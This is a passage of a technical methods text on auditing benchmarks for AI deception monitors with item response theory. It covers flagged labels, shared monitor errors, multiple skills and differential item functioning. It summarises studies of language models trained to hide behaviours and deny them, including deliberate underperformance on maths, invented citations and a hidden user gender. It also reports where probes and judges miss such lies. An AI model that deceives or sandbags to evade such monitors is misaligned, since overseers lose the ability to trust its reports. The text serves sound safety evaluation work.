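The average of z² over monitors, a statistic called outfit, should be about 1. For the flipped item above, it is about 4.2 even after the Rasch model has raised the item's estimated difficulty, mostly because weak monitors succeed far more often than predicted. Splitting the residuals by type of monitor also helps. If judges fail an item that equally skilled probes pass, the probes may have evidence that the judges lack, and the label may be correct.

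Only human review can settle what is wrong with a flagged item. Reviewers need the full transcript, any hidden prompt, the target model's answers under neutral conditions and its reasoning if available. They should not see the current label or the monitors' verdicts, which could sway them. They should also review a random sample of unflagged items, which is the only way to estimate how many errors the statistics missed.

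### How well these checks find bad items

The largest test so far used ordinary AI benchmarks. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected responses from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Some items require choosing the best of several responses, and others are multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics.

Their method uses the four-parameter model, in which d is the success rate that an item's curve approaches at very high skill. They fitted each item once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, then compared the likelihoods. If d = 0 fits better, success falls towards zero as skill rises, and the label is suspect. The table shows the share of top-ranked items that were mislabelled, leaving out items with no clear right answer:

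| Ranking method | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of d = 0 with d = 1 | 98% | 95% |
| Errors by the ten ablest models | 89% | 91.5% |
| Low item–rest correlation | 98% | 88% |
| Low discrimination, two-parameter model | 95% | 72.5% |
| Errors by all models | 80% | 73.5% |

The simple correlation did as well as the new method for the 100 most suspicious items, but the new method did better further down the list. Of the 874 items the new method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear answer, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag.

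These figures depend on GPT-5.4, which decided whether each label was right after reading other models' arguments for and against it. Land and Bikel reviewed the top flagged items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 caught many errors but sometimes defended a label when the item had no clear answer. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models on the panel. Removing it barely changed the ranking, though that can't rule out biases many models share.

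A smaller panel still worked fairly well. Precision in the top 100 was 97% with 57 models, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with 7. These results are encouraging for a pool of 30 monitors, but each smaller panel kept the full range of ability, and the original panel excluded models with very similar responses. The top 100 items are also only about 0.5% of those analysed, equivalent to the top five on a test of 1,000 transcripts.

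Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, measured how well different statistics rank known bad items above good ones. Their own statistic, the signed isotonic R², compares items two at a time. It fits the best non-decreasing curve that predicts one item from the other, takes the share of variance explained, and gives it a minus sign if the items are negatively associated. An item's score is its average over all the other items. The table gives each statistic's AUROC for telling bad items from good ones:

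| Statistic | High-school maths | GSM8K (maths problems) | MMLU, five subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Item–rest correlation | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Discrimination | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 |
| Difficulty | 0.670 | 0.746 | 0.761 |

The new statistic clearly helped on only one of the three benchmarks. Difficulty (bottom row) was the weakest guide to wrong labels on all three, so an analyst who reviews the hardest items first will spend much of the time on correctly labelled ones.

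Even 0.87 leaves many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are bad and the scores of good and bad items follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that catches 25 of the bad items will also flag about 53 good ones. Hardy and colleagues therefore describe their score as a way to prioritise human review. The score can't distinguish a wrong answer key from faulty grading, an ambiguous question or an item that tests some other skill, and it may flag too many items if a test measures several skills.

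Both studies audited labels that were mostly easier to check than a label of deception. For example, one flagged question asks how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The benchmark's answer is 150, but multiplying the numbers gives 240. A label of deception depends on what a language model believed, which can't be calculated this way.

### When most monitors share a mistake

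All the statistical checks assume that better monitors are more likely to agree with a correct label. But the analyst uses the same labels and responses to work out which monitors are better. If most of the monitors rely on one cue, the checks can flag the wrong items.

In an invented example, 24 of 30 monitors treat any denial of knowledge as a lie. This cue works on most of the test, so these monitors average 80% on the other items, while the remaining six average 65%. Within each group, scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The test also includes an honest denial that is correctly labelled. The 24 fail this item and the six pass it, so its item–rest correlation is −0.77, and the label looks flipped. If the denial had been wrongly labelled a lie, the correlation would be +0.77, and the item would appear to separate strong monitors from weak ones very well.

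Real systems can also make correctly labelled items look mislabelled. Land and Bikel treated all the items in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as correctly labelled because experts had written and validated them. Their method still flagged six of the 165 as mislabelled. Weaker models seemed to guess on these questions, while stronger ones settled on the same plausible wrong answer. A lie that fools only sophisticated monitors would produce the same pattern. Monitors can also do worse than chance on correctly labelled items because they rely on a confounder, such as tone.

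An item that every model gets wrong is harder to interpret. Land and Bikel found 27 items on which every generative model disagreed with the label, and judged 22 of them mislabelled and five subjective, so none was simply hard. A lie that every monitor misses may still be correctly labelled, because existing monitors do badly on whole categories of lies, whereas the models in that study were strong at the tasks and agreed with most labels. Reviewers should check such items first, without presuming that the labels are wrong.

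Labellers and monitors may also share mistakes. If one language model assigns the labels and similar models serve as judges, the judges will be marked correct when they repeat the labeller's errors. Training a monitor on data like the benchmark's raises a related problem. On preference items flagged as mislabelled, one reward model (a model trained to score responses) agreed with the faulty labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suspect that it had seen the benchmark data or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark, though they could not inspect its training data. Once reviewers have identified some bad labels, an analyst can run the same test on monitors.

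### Whether the labels mean deception at all

A more basic objection is that a whole dataset's labels may rest on a doubtful idea of what the target model was doing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, which it defines as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome.

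One argument is that a misleading response may be a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may just be carrying out a learned response. To show that a response is strategic, researchers would have to vary what the model takes its audience to believe and see whether its behaviour changes to match. They would also have to rule out simpler explanations, which takes a separate investigation for each behaviour.

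Role-play can also make it unclear whether a response is deceptive. In one scenario from MASK, the system prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When asked who would probably write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for real users' prompts. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have prompted those answers, so this doesn't prove that the model was treating the scenario as fiction when it responded.

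The prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. This did not happen when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, and after most MASK scenarios a single request to stop role-playing was enough to make the model drop its claim. They conclude that the first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was a sincere error, although it contradicts what Gemini says elsewhere.

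They considered five ways round these problems:

- **Detect known falsehoods and ignore intent.** These are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers must still establish what the model believes, whether role-play counts and whether the prompt changed the belief.
- **Take labels from the model's written reasoning.** This works when the model states a plan to deceive. It treats all silent deception as honest, so it can't show whether a monitor would catch it.
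- **Train a model to hold a known belief and deny it.** Training may produce only a reflex, and attempts to implant beliefs sometimes fail, so someone still has to check the belief.
- **Study deception in realistic tasks.** Actions can reveal beliefs better than words do, but there are more rival explanations for each action.
- **Hope that monitors generalise from simple lies.** They might, but testing this requires trustworthy examples of strategic deception.

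Researchers who define lying relative to belief accept much of this and set a narrower goal. Hopkins and colleagues argue that their factual cases avoid the question of intent. If a model contradicts its own neutral answer and then keeps to the new answer, something has gone wrong, whether we call it lying or inconsistency.

This answers the demand for proof of strategy well, since an auditor has reason to care about a model that contradicts itself under pressure, but it is weaker on the problem of changed beliefs. Hopkins and colleagues concede that a model playing a public-relations officer may hold different beliefs in that role. If so, their labels are wrong, and a monitor trained on them learns to detect a change of context. Cooney and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition, under which the model must hold the contrary belief in the same context as the false statement. Gemini's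 claim to be Qwen would be a lie under a looser definition that accepts a belief shown in any context.

Item statistics can't show which of these definitions to use. If a dataset consistently labels role-play as lying, and good monitors consistently detect role-play, every item may fit the model well, but the test will then measure skill at detecting role-play.

### What researchers found when they checked labels

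Frequent label changes on review are the clearest sign of trouble in deception data. In the study by Hopkins and colleagues that Anthropic published in August 2026, GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the labels, and the changes were not spread evenly. For self-sycophancy, which tests whether a model judges a message differently when it is presented as the model's own, 46% of labels were unstable.

Some of the original labelling errors came from a simple rule that marked the target model's answer as sycophantic if it moved towards the user's opinion after a hint. But adding a hint can change an answer at random in either direction, so every random move towards the user was labelled as deception.

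GPT-5's labels can also be wrong. One human annotator checked about ten examples per category and agreed with GPT-5 on all the sycophancy cases, 90% of the deliberate underperformance, 80% of the factual lies and 60% of the games. With ten examples, 80% agreement is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. The annotator did not check self-sycophancy, the category with the least stable labels. GPT-5 was also instructed to count a conflict with the task's correct answer as evidence of a lie, while excluding honest mistakes, so its labels depend partly on whether a statement is true, as well as on whether the model making it believes it.

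Cooney and colleagues found a different weakness in the harm-pressure choice data from Liars' Bench, which use multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. They had a model trained without the usual refusals check the answer keys. It disagreed with the key for 13% of the Llama responses labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. A wrong key doesn't always make the label wrong, because a model can lie by abandoning an answer it mistakenly believes. But it weakens the evidence that the model knew the correct answer, and it can lower the score of a judge that does. The checking model also makes mistakes, and Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much the wrong keys affect published results.

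They also reviewed seven families of openly available models trained to deceive or hide something. For three families, the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. For another three, a learned reflex could explain the evidence of belief. The evidence was best for the models that hide the user's gender, but it was uneven. One model trained to treat users as female assumed they were male 23% of the time on new tasks that depended on gender.

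Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models, using two versions of Qwen and seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or deliberately failing mathematics questions asked in English. Each model reasons openly about its behaviour before denying it in its answer. They discarded responses in which the reasoning did not clearly show the model's belief.

The models' written reasoning might have been a reflex, because they had been trained on such reasoning. The researchers therefore gave the gender and mathematics models new tasks that drew on the belief indirectly, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the form of the verb depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one, and the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. The other seven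 models did not take this test, so the evidence for their beliefs comes only from their written reasoning.

The table shows how much worse most monitors did on these 13 models than on the same base models when prompted to lie (all figures are medians):

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
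| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge that read the models' reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because every lie in the test had passed a filter for beliefs visible in that reasoning. Part of the probes' decline comes from their thresholds, since both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75.

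To separate the effect of training from the effect of the behaviour, the group prompted an ordinary Qwen model to hide the user's gender. The instruction-trained probe and the unrelated-questions classifier stayed near chance, so they fail on this kind of lie even when the model has not been trained to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its failure on the trained models.

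Cooney and colleagues point out that showing a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires detecting the lie by some method. A test limited to verified lies therefore leaves out those that no available method can detect, so its difficulty estimates will tend to be too low for any monitor that uses the same evidence as the verifiers.

### Which items to keep, relabel or drop

Whether an item is hard or wrongly labelled should be decided by evidence about the target model's belief, never by a vote among the monitors under test. Useful evidence includes consistent answers to several neutral phrasings of the same question, actions that make sense only if the model holds the belief, and reasoning in which the model states it.

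| What reviewers find | What to do |
|---|---|
| The evidence supports the label | Keep the item, however few monitors succeed |
| The label is sound, but some monitors can't access the evidence | Keep the item, and report results separately for monitors with and without access |
| The evidence supports the opposite label | Relabel the item, record the change and refit the model |
| The evidence can't settle the label, or both labels are defensible | Drop the item from the score, but leave it in the published data with the reason |

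If many items from one source fail for the same reason, the reviewers should check the rule that produced the labels and re-examine every item from that source, including those that fit well.

Deleting every item that fits badly would save time but damage the test. By Land and Bikel's own standard, about 166 of the 874 items they flagged had sound labels. In a deception test, the sound items lost this way would tend to be those that contradict most monitors, including lies that only a new kind of monitor can catch. Each round of deletion would also raise the average discrimination of the remaining items, so the test would appear to improve while increasingly rewarding what most monitors already do. Analysts should write down their rule for dropping items before they see which monitors it favours, then publish the ranking with and without the dropped items.

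## Checking whether monitors share a single skill

The models so far represent each monitor's skill with a single number, θ. But a monitor that catches invented facts may miss false denials of knowledge, and two of the monitors from *Aletheia's Quest* performed equally well on Iris but very differently on Notus. If monitors have several skills, θ combines them in proportions that depend on the mix of lies in the test.

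### What a single scale assumes

A single scale assumes local independence: among monitors of equal skill, success on one item gives no information about success on another. For items i and j,

P(both correct | θ) = Pᵢ(θ) × Pⱼ(θ).

Across the whole pool of monitors, success on the two items is usually correlated, since skilled monitors tend to get both right. The assumption is that skill accounts for all of that correlation.

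If two lies each fool half of the monitors at a given skill level, local independence implies that 25% of those monitors catch both. If 40% catch both, the lies have something in common besides the skill being measured. They may be near copies, in which case the test counts the same evidence twice. Or they may both require a second skill, such as judging whether the target model knows the answer.

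### Residual correlations and near-duplicates

The usual check is the statistic Yen's Q3. After fitting the one-skill model, the analyst subtracts the predicted chance of success from each response, then correlates these differences between pairs of items. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* treats a pair as dependent if its correlation is more than 0.2 above the average for all pairs. *Validation of the Dutch version of the Swallowing Quality-of-Life Questionnaire (DSWAL-QoL)* uses 0.3.

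With 30 monitors, neither cutoff works for individual pairs of transcripts. The correlation between two unrelated sets of residuals has a standard error of about 0.19, so roughly 14% of independent pairs would exceed the lower cutoff. A test of 1,000 transcripts has 499,500 pairs, which means about 70,000 false alarms. Even with 192 respondents, there would be about 1,400 false alarms.

Averaging over groups of transcripts is more practical. The analyst compares the average residual correlation within a group, such as transcripts that share a system prompt, with the average between groups. To see how large a gap chance can produce, the analyst simulates response matrices from the fitted one-skill model and repeats the calculation on each.

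Near-duplicates are easiest to find by searching the transcripts for shared questions, system prompts or replies. They reduce the effective length of a test, just as variants of one method reduce the effective size of a pool. If 1,000 transcripts fall into 20 groups of 50, with an average residual correlation of 0.1 within groups, the test is as informative as 169 independent transcripts. The true standard error of a monitor's skill is then about 2.4 times the reported one.

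The Dutch swallowing study describes merging dependent items into one "super-item" as a remedy. A monitor's score on a super-item could be the share of the merged items it gets right. Reviewing the content of dependent pairs isn't enough. In *Development and Psychometric Assessment of a Measurement Instrument for Functioning*, questions about numbness at rest and numbness during activity had an adjusted residual correlation of 0.70, and the researchers judged them distinct rather than redundant. That is a good reason to keep both questions, but treating them as independent still overstates the scale's precision.

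Separate skills can also look like one when the test examples share a format. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) perfectly separated lies from honest answers on the other two. But every lie came from the same role-play template, and every honest answer from a short, direct question. A probe that detected only the template would have scored just as well, so a test for a common skill needs lies that differ in format as well as subject.

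### Models with more than one skill

Written out for two skills, the multidimensional model that Zhao and colleagues fitted to text detectors is

P(correct) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d),

where the a's are the item's weights and d sets how hard it is. Because the terms add, strength in one skill can make up for weakness in the other. The axes are arbitrary: rotating them changes every skill and weight but no prediction. Analysts can fix them by letting each item depend only on the skill for its own type of lie, and allowing those skills to be correlated.

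A bifactor model has a general skill g, which matters on every item, and a specific skill s for each type of lie:

P(correct) = σ(a₀g + aₖsₖ − d), for an item of type k.

The specific skill describes how much better or worse a monitor does on that type than its general skill would predict. Suppose a monitor has a general skill of 1, a specific skill of 0.5 for fabrications and a specific skill of −2 for denials of knowledge. If both weights are 1 and d is 0, it catches 82% of the fabrications and 27% of the denials. A monitor whose skills are all 0 catches 50% of each, so it has less general skill but is the better choice for denials.

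Thirty monitors are too few to estimate two separate weights for every item. A simpler version sets all the weights to 1 and estimates only how much g and s vary across monitors. If g accounts for half of the variance in skill and the test covers five types of lie, a monitor's average skill over those types correlates at 0.91 with g, but only at 0.65 with its skill on a sixth type. Adding more types to the test can't raise the correlation with skill on an untested type above 0.71.

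### Comparing the models on held-out responses

Adding skills to an item response model always improves its fit to the data used to estimate it, so models with different numbers of skills need to be compared on withheld responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted models with one to four skills, or dimensions, to the responses of 134 language models on 5,055 safety items. They withheld a fifth of the language models at a time and calculated the log-likelihood of the withheld responses. It rose by 14,718 with the second dimension, 6,794 with the third and 2,286 with the fourth. BIC favoured two dimensions, while AIC, calculated on the fitted data, favoured four.

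They also ran a factor analysis on the models' estimated abilities on the eight benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They called the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm", though they acknowledge that the data leave it unclear whether there are two or three. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01), so a single safety score would combine two nearly unrelated qualities.

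Two of the strictness factor's benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, while a third rewards answering harmless ones. Ability on the third correlates at about −0.7 with ability on the other two. Readiness to flag has the same effect on monitors, making them more accurate on lies and less accurate on honest answers. A factor analysis of correct verdicts on single transcripts could therefore find two dimensions even when the monitors share a single skill. Recording which answer in each matched pair scored higher avoids this problem.

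Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared a wider set of structures on more than 4,000 language models and six capability benchmarks. RMSEA measures how badly a structure fits the correlations between items, and the last column shows how well it predicted held-out responses:

| Structure | RMSEA (lower is better) | Held-out AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One general skill | 0.06 | 0.90 |
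| Unrelated skills, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Correlated skills, one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific skills | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The most flexible structure fitted best but predicted poorly, and the researchers preferred the plain bifactor model. Flexible structures could still fit well after the researchers assigned items to benchmarks at random. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a set of lie types is real, and an analyst should repeat the comparison with shuffled type labels.

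When withholding monitors from the pool, the analyst should again keep families together. The analyst should then estimate a withheld monitor's skills from some transcripts and predict its results on others. Near-duplicate transcripts must stay on the same side of that split. Otherwise, a model with several skills can predict better than a single-skill model merely by matching copies.

### Evidence for separate skills

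Nobody appears to have run these comparisons on deception monitors, and people differ too little in lie-detection skill for human data to help much. Most of the evidence concerns whether a monitor trained on one type of lie works on another. That evidence is indirect. Poor transfer shows that a training method is narrow, but the number of dimensions depends on how success varies across the whole pool.

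Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the honest and deceptive instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and none of the other three factors explained more than 2.7%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. These figures don't show that there are several skills, because the instructions would explain just as much variance if some of them produced better probes on every dataset. If there were separate skills, different instructions would work best on different datasets. The analysis did not test for this interaction because it did not include the test dataset as a factor.

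Their comparison of probes across ten datasets is more relevant. The best single probe, which they chose using 150 separate transcripts from three of the datasets, beat the generic probe's average by 0.032. Picking the best type-specific probe for each dataset increased the gain to 0.108, but this figure is inflated because they picked those probes after seeing the results.

We can roughly estimate the inflation from the standard error of the AUROCs, which averages about 0.04 given the sizes of the datasets. If 16 equally good probes had independent errors, the best would beat their average by 1.77 standard errors, or about 0.065. But the probes score the same transcripts, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the inflation falls to about 0.045, and real differences between the probes would reduce it further. Luck could therefore explain a substantial part of the 0.108,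 but probably not most of it.

The researchers' split-half check also suggests the choices were not mostly luck. They picked the best probe on half of a dataset, and it came first again on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance. If they had reported that probe's AUROC on the second half, they would have measured the gain without inflating it.

The comparison has other weaknesses. One dataset, MASK's known facts, contributes 0.032 of the 0.108 gain. The researchers describe the best single probe as chosen "without using taxonomy", which seems to mean that the type-specific probes weren't candidates. If so, part of the gain may come from having better candidates. A fairer test would compare the best probe for each dataset with the best single probe from the same 16.

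The group then generated a test set for each of the 16 types of deception. On 8 of these sets, the probe for that type ranked in the top three, compared with the 3 sets expected by chance. Many probes did well on several of the test sets, and the researchers concede that the probes are partly detecting a shared signal of deceptive intent. The 16 probes' scores also fell into four clusters, so there are probably far fewer than 16 skills.

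The fine-tuned detectors of Hopkins and colleagues show a clearer failure to transfer. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma-3 models on half of the lie types, and on the other half these models did hardly better than the same models prompted without fine-tuning. On the trained types, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, a gain of 1.97 in d′. If the other types also started at 0.60, their rise to 0.70–0.75 is a gain of only 0.38 to 0.60 in d′, so 20–30% of the improvement carried over.

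Detectors transferred between settings that were similar on the surface. Those trained on one kind of sycophancy worked reasonably well on others, and training on denials of ability in an ASCII task helped detect deliberate underperformance at chess. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and adding more types of lie to the training data did not improve transfer. Noisy labels could also explain these results, because a detector can learn whatever the examples labeled as lies in one setting have in common, even if that isn't lying.

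In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa and colleagues tested whether the form of the lies in the training data matters. They trained probes on the standard data alone or with added fabrications, exaggerations, omissions or a mixture of all three, then tested them on four datasets at two depths in the model. At the shallower layer, each dataset had a different winner:

| Test dataset | Best training data, shallower layer | Best training data, deeper layer |
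|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Exaggerations | Fabrications |
| Gender secret | Standard data only | Standard data only |
| Harm-pressure choice | Fabrications | Omissions |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Omissions | Omissions |

The mixture won none of the eight comparisons, but any one option would have a 17% chance of this if all five were equally good and the comparisons were independent. Noise alone would also produce different winners, and the researchers ran no significance tests, so the table is weak evidence for separate skills.

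Their results on the knowledge report are stronger evidence. Most of their probes on Mistral scored between 0.12 and 0.16 there, far below chance, although a probe trained on half of that dataset scored about 0.95 on the other half. The low-scoring probes did separate lies from honest answers, but they tended to rate the honest answers as more deceptive. Wording may be the cause, since nearly all of these lies deny knowledge. Averaging this dataset with the others hides a failure that an auditor needs to see.

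### Evidence for a common part

Poor transfer doesn't rule out a common signal. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of true and false statement, from definitions to ethics. Each probe worked on the other four kinds, but the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A single probe trained on all the data did well on everything.

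This joint probe shows that one monitor can handle many types of lie, but those types may not share a signal, because Llama's activations have 8,192 dimensions, enough for a single direction to add up several unrelated signals. After removing the general directions they had found, Ying and colleagues could still train probes that were accurate on one kind of statement and near chance on the rest. They conclude that general and specific directions coexist, which fits a bifactor model better than a model with only one shared skill or only separate skills.

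Al Zami and colleagues built a detector with a similar structure. On three of four target models, their role-play direction ranked lies across Liars' Bench better than probes trained on a single dataset did. They added a second direction for lies about knowledge. To find it, they inserted the same denial of knowledge after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, then compared the activations. When lies and honest denials had identical wording, this direction separated them on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. Adding it to the role-play direction left Llama's average over five datasets about the same, improved transfer on two other models, and reduced it on one.

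Results from prompted judges suggest a larger shared component. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B scored 0.98–0.99 with simple prompts, while Gemma-3-27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the lie and the prompt, and smaller models were near chance. A skill that grows with general capability would produce this pattern. But Qwen3-235B's scores are so close to the maximum that differences between lie types are hard to see. Each model also answered questions about its own lies, so the larger models may have faced easier items.

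In the IRT study of text detectors by Zhao and colleagues, all 14 detectors had their highest value on the same one of five dimensions. They call this dimension a general ability, which would be direct evidence of a shared skill, but it may partly reflect how freely a detector flags text. It has a correlation of 0.87 with F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, and F1 also rewards flagging freely. On their balanced benchmark, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.667, and RoBERTa-Large scored 0.665 with an accuracy of 50.5%. DetectGPT had the highest AUROC but the lowest F1 and the lowest value on the supposed general ability.

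The published scores imply that DetectGPT flagged about 50% of the texts, while Fast-DetectGPT, which scores highest on this dimension, flagged about 75%. The rank correlation between the dimension and the share of texts flagged is about 0.8 among the 11 detectors that need no training, but only 0.4 across all 14. The dimension may largely measure how often a detector flags text. A smaller dimension correlates with AUROC (0.77) and accuracy (0.82), so it seems closer to skill. The study did not test whether one dimension would be enough.

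### One score, a profile or both

| Result of the checks | What to report |
|---|---|
| One skill predicts held-out responses as well as several do, and groups of transcripts show little residual correlation | One score |
| Several skills predict better, and skills on different types of lie have weak or negative correlations | A profile with a score for each type |
| A bifactor model predicts best, and the general skill helps on every type | A common score, with specific scores beside it |

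An overall number can accompany a profile if its weights reflect a stated use, such as auditing a model for hidden knowledge. The components should also be scored in the same direction. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged their three refusal benchmarks as published, 25 well-chosen items reproduced the resulting ranking with a correlation of 0.79. After they reversed the benchmark that rewards answering, the correlation was 0.96. A monitor's below-chance result on one type of lie should stay visible as a failure, because reversing it would require knowing the type in advance.

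Specific scores need enough transcripts to be useful. If there are only 30 lies of one type, a monitor's common score may predict its future results on that type better than its specific score does. The analyst can check this on held-out transcripts and publish only the specific scores that improve the prediction.

For probes, a profile of separate scores is the safer choice for now, because the same probe can be nearly perfect on one type of lie and worse than guessing on another. A common score alongside specific ones is more plausible for prompted judges, but testing this will require transcripts hard enough that even the best judges don't score near the maximum.

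## Testing whether items favour one kind of monitor

Different kinds of monitor use different evidence, so an item can be harder for one kind than for another. For example, a false denial of knowledge can give a probe more evidence than it gives a judge. A judge can check the arithmetic in a false sum, while a probe trained on other lies may miss the lie. A test with many items of either sort favours the kind of monitor that finds them easier to detect.

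Psychometricians call this differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF if monitors from two groups have different chances of success on it although their skill is the same:

P(correct | θ, group 1) ≠ P(correct | θ, group 2) for some skill θ.

The condition of equal skill matters because one group may simply be better. In this invented example, transcript readers (judges and other monitors that see only text) and probes do equally well within each band of skill:

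| Skill band | Readers | Probes | Success rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 30 | 40% |
| Middle | 20 | 20 | 60% |
| High | 60 | 10 | 80% |

Overall, 71% of the readers and 53% of the probes succeed on this item. The whole gap exists because a larger share of the readers are in the high band, so the item still shows no DIF. Dropping it as unfair to probes would hide a real difference in skill.

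### Which groups to compare

The most useful comparison is between probes and transcript readers, because they use different evidence. Another is between monitors built on different model families. For instance, a judge based on Qwen may interpret Qwen's transcripts more easily than one based on Gemma does.

A third comparison is between two versions of an item, such as the same question put to two target models or the same transcript in two languages. The same monitors can judge both versions, so the analyst compares the item's difficulty in the two versions, after adjusting for whether one version of the whole test is harder.

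Sometimes nobody knows in advance which groups of respondents to compare. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses a statistical model that places respondents and items on a shared map. After allowing for overall performance and item difficulty, a respondent is more likely to answer an item correctly if the two are close together on the map. The study covers 1,348 language models on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning tasks. Two of the language models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differ by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but one is better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. A similar map of monitors might show that probes trained on different lies are as far from each other as probes are from judges.

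### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

DIF is uniform when the item favours the same group by the same amount, in log odds, at every skill level. It is non-uniform when the advantage changes with skill, and it may even reverse. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 for both groups, but a discrimination of 2 for readers and 0.5 for probes:

| Skill | Readers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
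| 1 | 88% | 62% |

This item favours probes among weak monitors and readers among strong ones. If each group has as many monitors at ability −1 as at ability 1, the two advantages cancel, and a test that measures only the average advantage will not detect them.

### The Mantel–Haenszel test, worked through

The Mantel–Haenszel test sorts monitors into bands of similar skill, compares the two groups within each band and combines the results. Here are invented verdicts on one item from 150 monitor variants, 90 of them readers and 60 probes:

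| Skill band | Readers right | Readers wrong | Probes right | Probes wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 18 | 4 | 16 | 2.67 |
| Middle | 20 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 3.00 |
| High | 27 | 3 | 15 | 5 | 3.00 |

In each row, call the four counts A, B, C and D from left to right, and call their total n. The row's odds ratio is AD/(BC), the readers' odds of success divided by the probes' odds. The common odds ratio combines the rows:

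α = Σ(AD/n) / Σ(BC/n) = 11.34/3.94 = 2.88.

A reader's odds of success are therefore nearly three times those of an equally skilled probe. The ratio is about the same in every band, so this DIF looks uniform. Under the Rasch model, ln α is the difference in the item's difficulty between the two groups, so the item is about 1.06 units harder for probes.

Testing agencies usually convert the ratio to the delta scale of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which multiplies ln α by −2.35. The result here is −2.48, and the minus sign means that the item favours readers, whom the analyst chose as the reference group. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, set out the usual classes:

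- **A, negligible:** the absolute value is below 1 or not significantly different from zero.
- **B, intermediate:** the item meets the conditions for neither A nor C.
- **C, large:** the absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.

On the odds scale, the cutoffs of 1 and 1.5 correspond to ratios of about 1.5 and 1.9. A ratio of 2.88 is therefore large in size, but the class also depends on its uncertainty. The variance of ln α is approximately

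Σ[(AD + αBC)(A + D + α(B + C))/n²] / (2[Σ(AD/n)]²).

This gives 0.152, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.92 on the delta scale. The 95% interval runs from about −4.3 to −0.7. The effect is clearly different from zero, but its size is not quite significantly greater than 1. With 150 monitors, a threefold difference in odds therefore puts the item in class B, just short of "large".

### Logistic regression and the likelihood-ratio test

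Logistic regression uses each monitor's estimated skill directly, without bands. With G equal to 1 for a reader and 0 for a probe, the model is

logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG.

If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, the item shows no DIF. If only β₂ is nonzero, the DIF is uniform, and if β₃ is nonzero, the advantage changes with skill. In the worked example, β₂ would be close to ln α. In the example with unequal discriminations, β₂ is 0 and β₃ is 1.5, so this regression can detect DIF that the Mantel–Haenszel test misses.

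Both methods treat the skill estimates as exact, which can create false DIF on a short test when one group is better on average. A reader and a probe with the same score probably differ in true skill, because each one's true skill tends to be closer to its own group's mean than its score suggests.

The IRT likelihood-ratio test avoids this by estimating the skill distributions and the item parameters together. The analyst fits the model twice:

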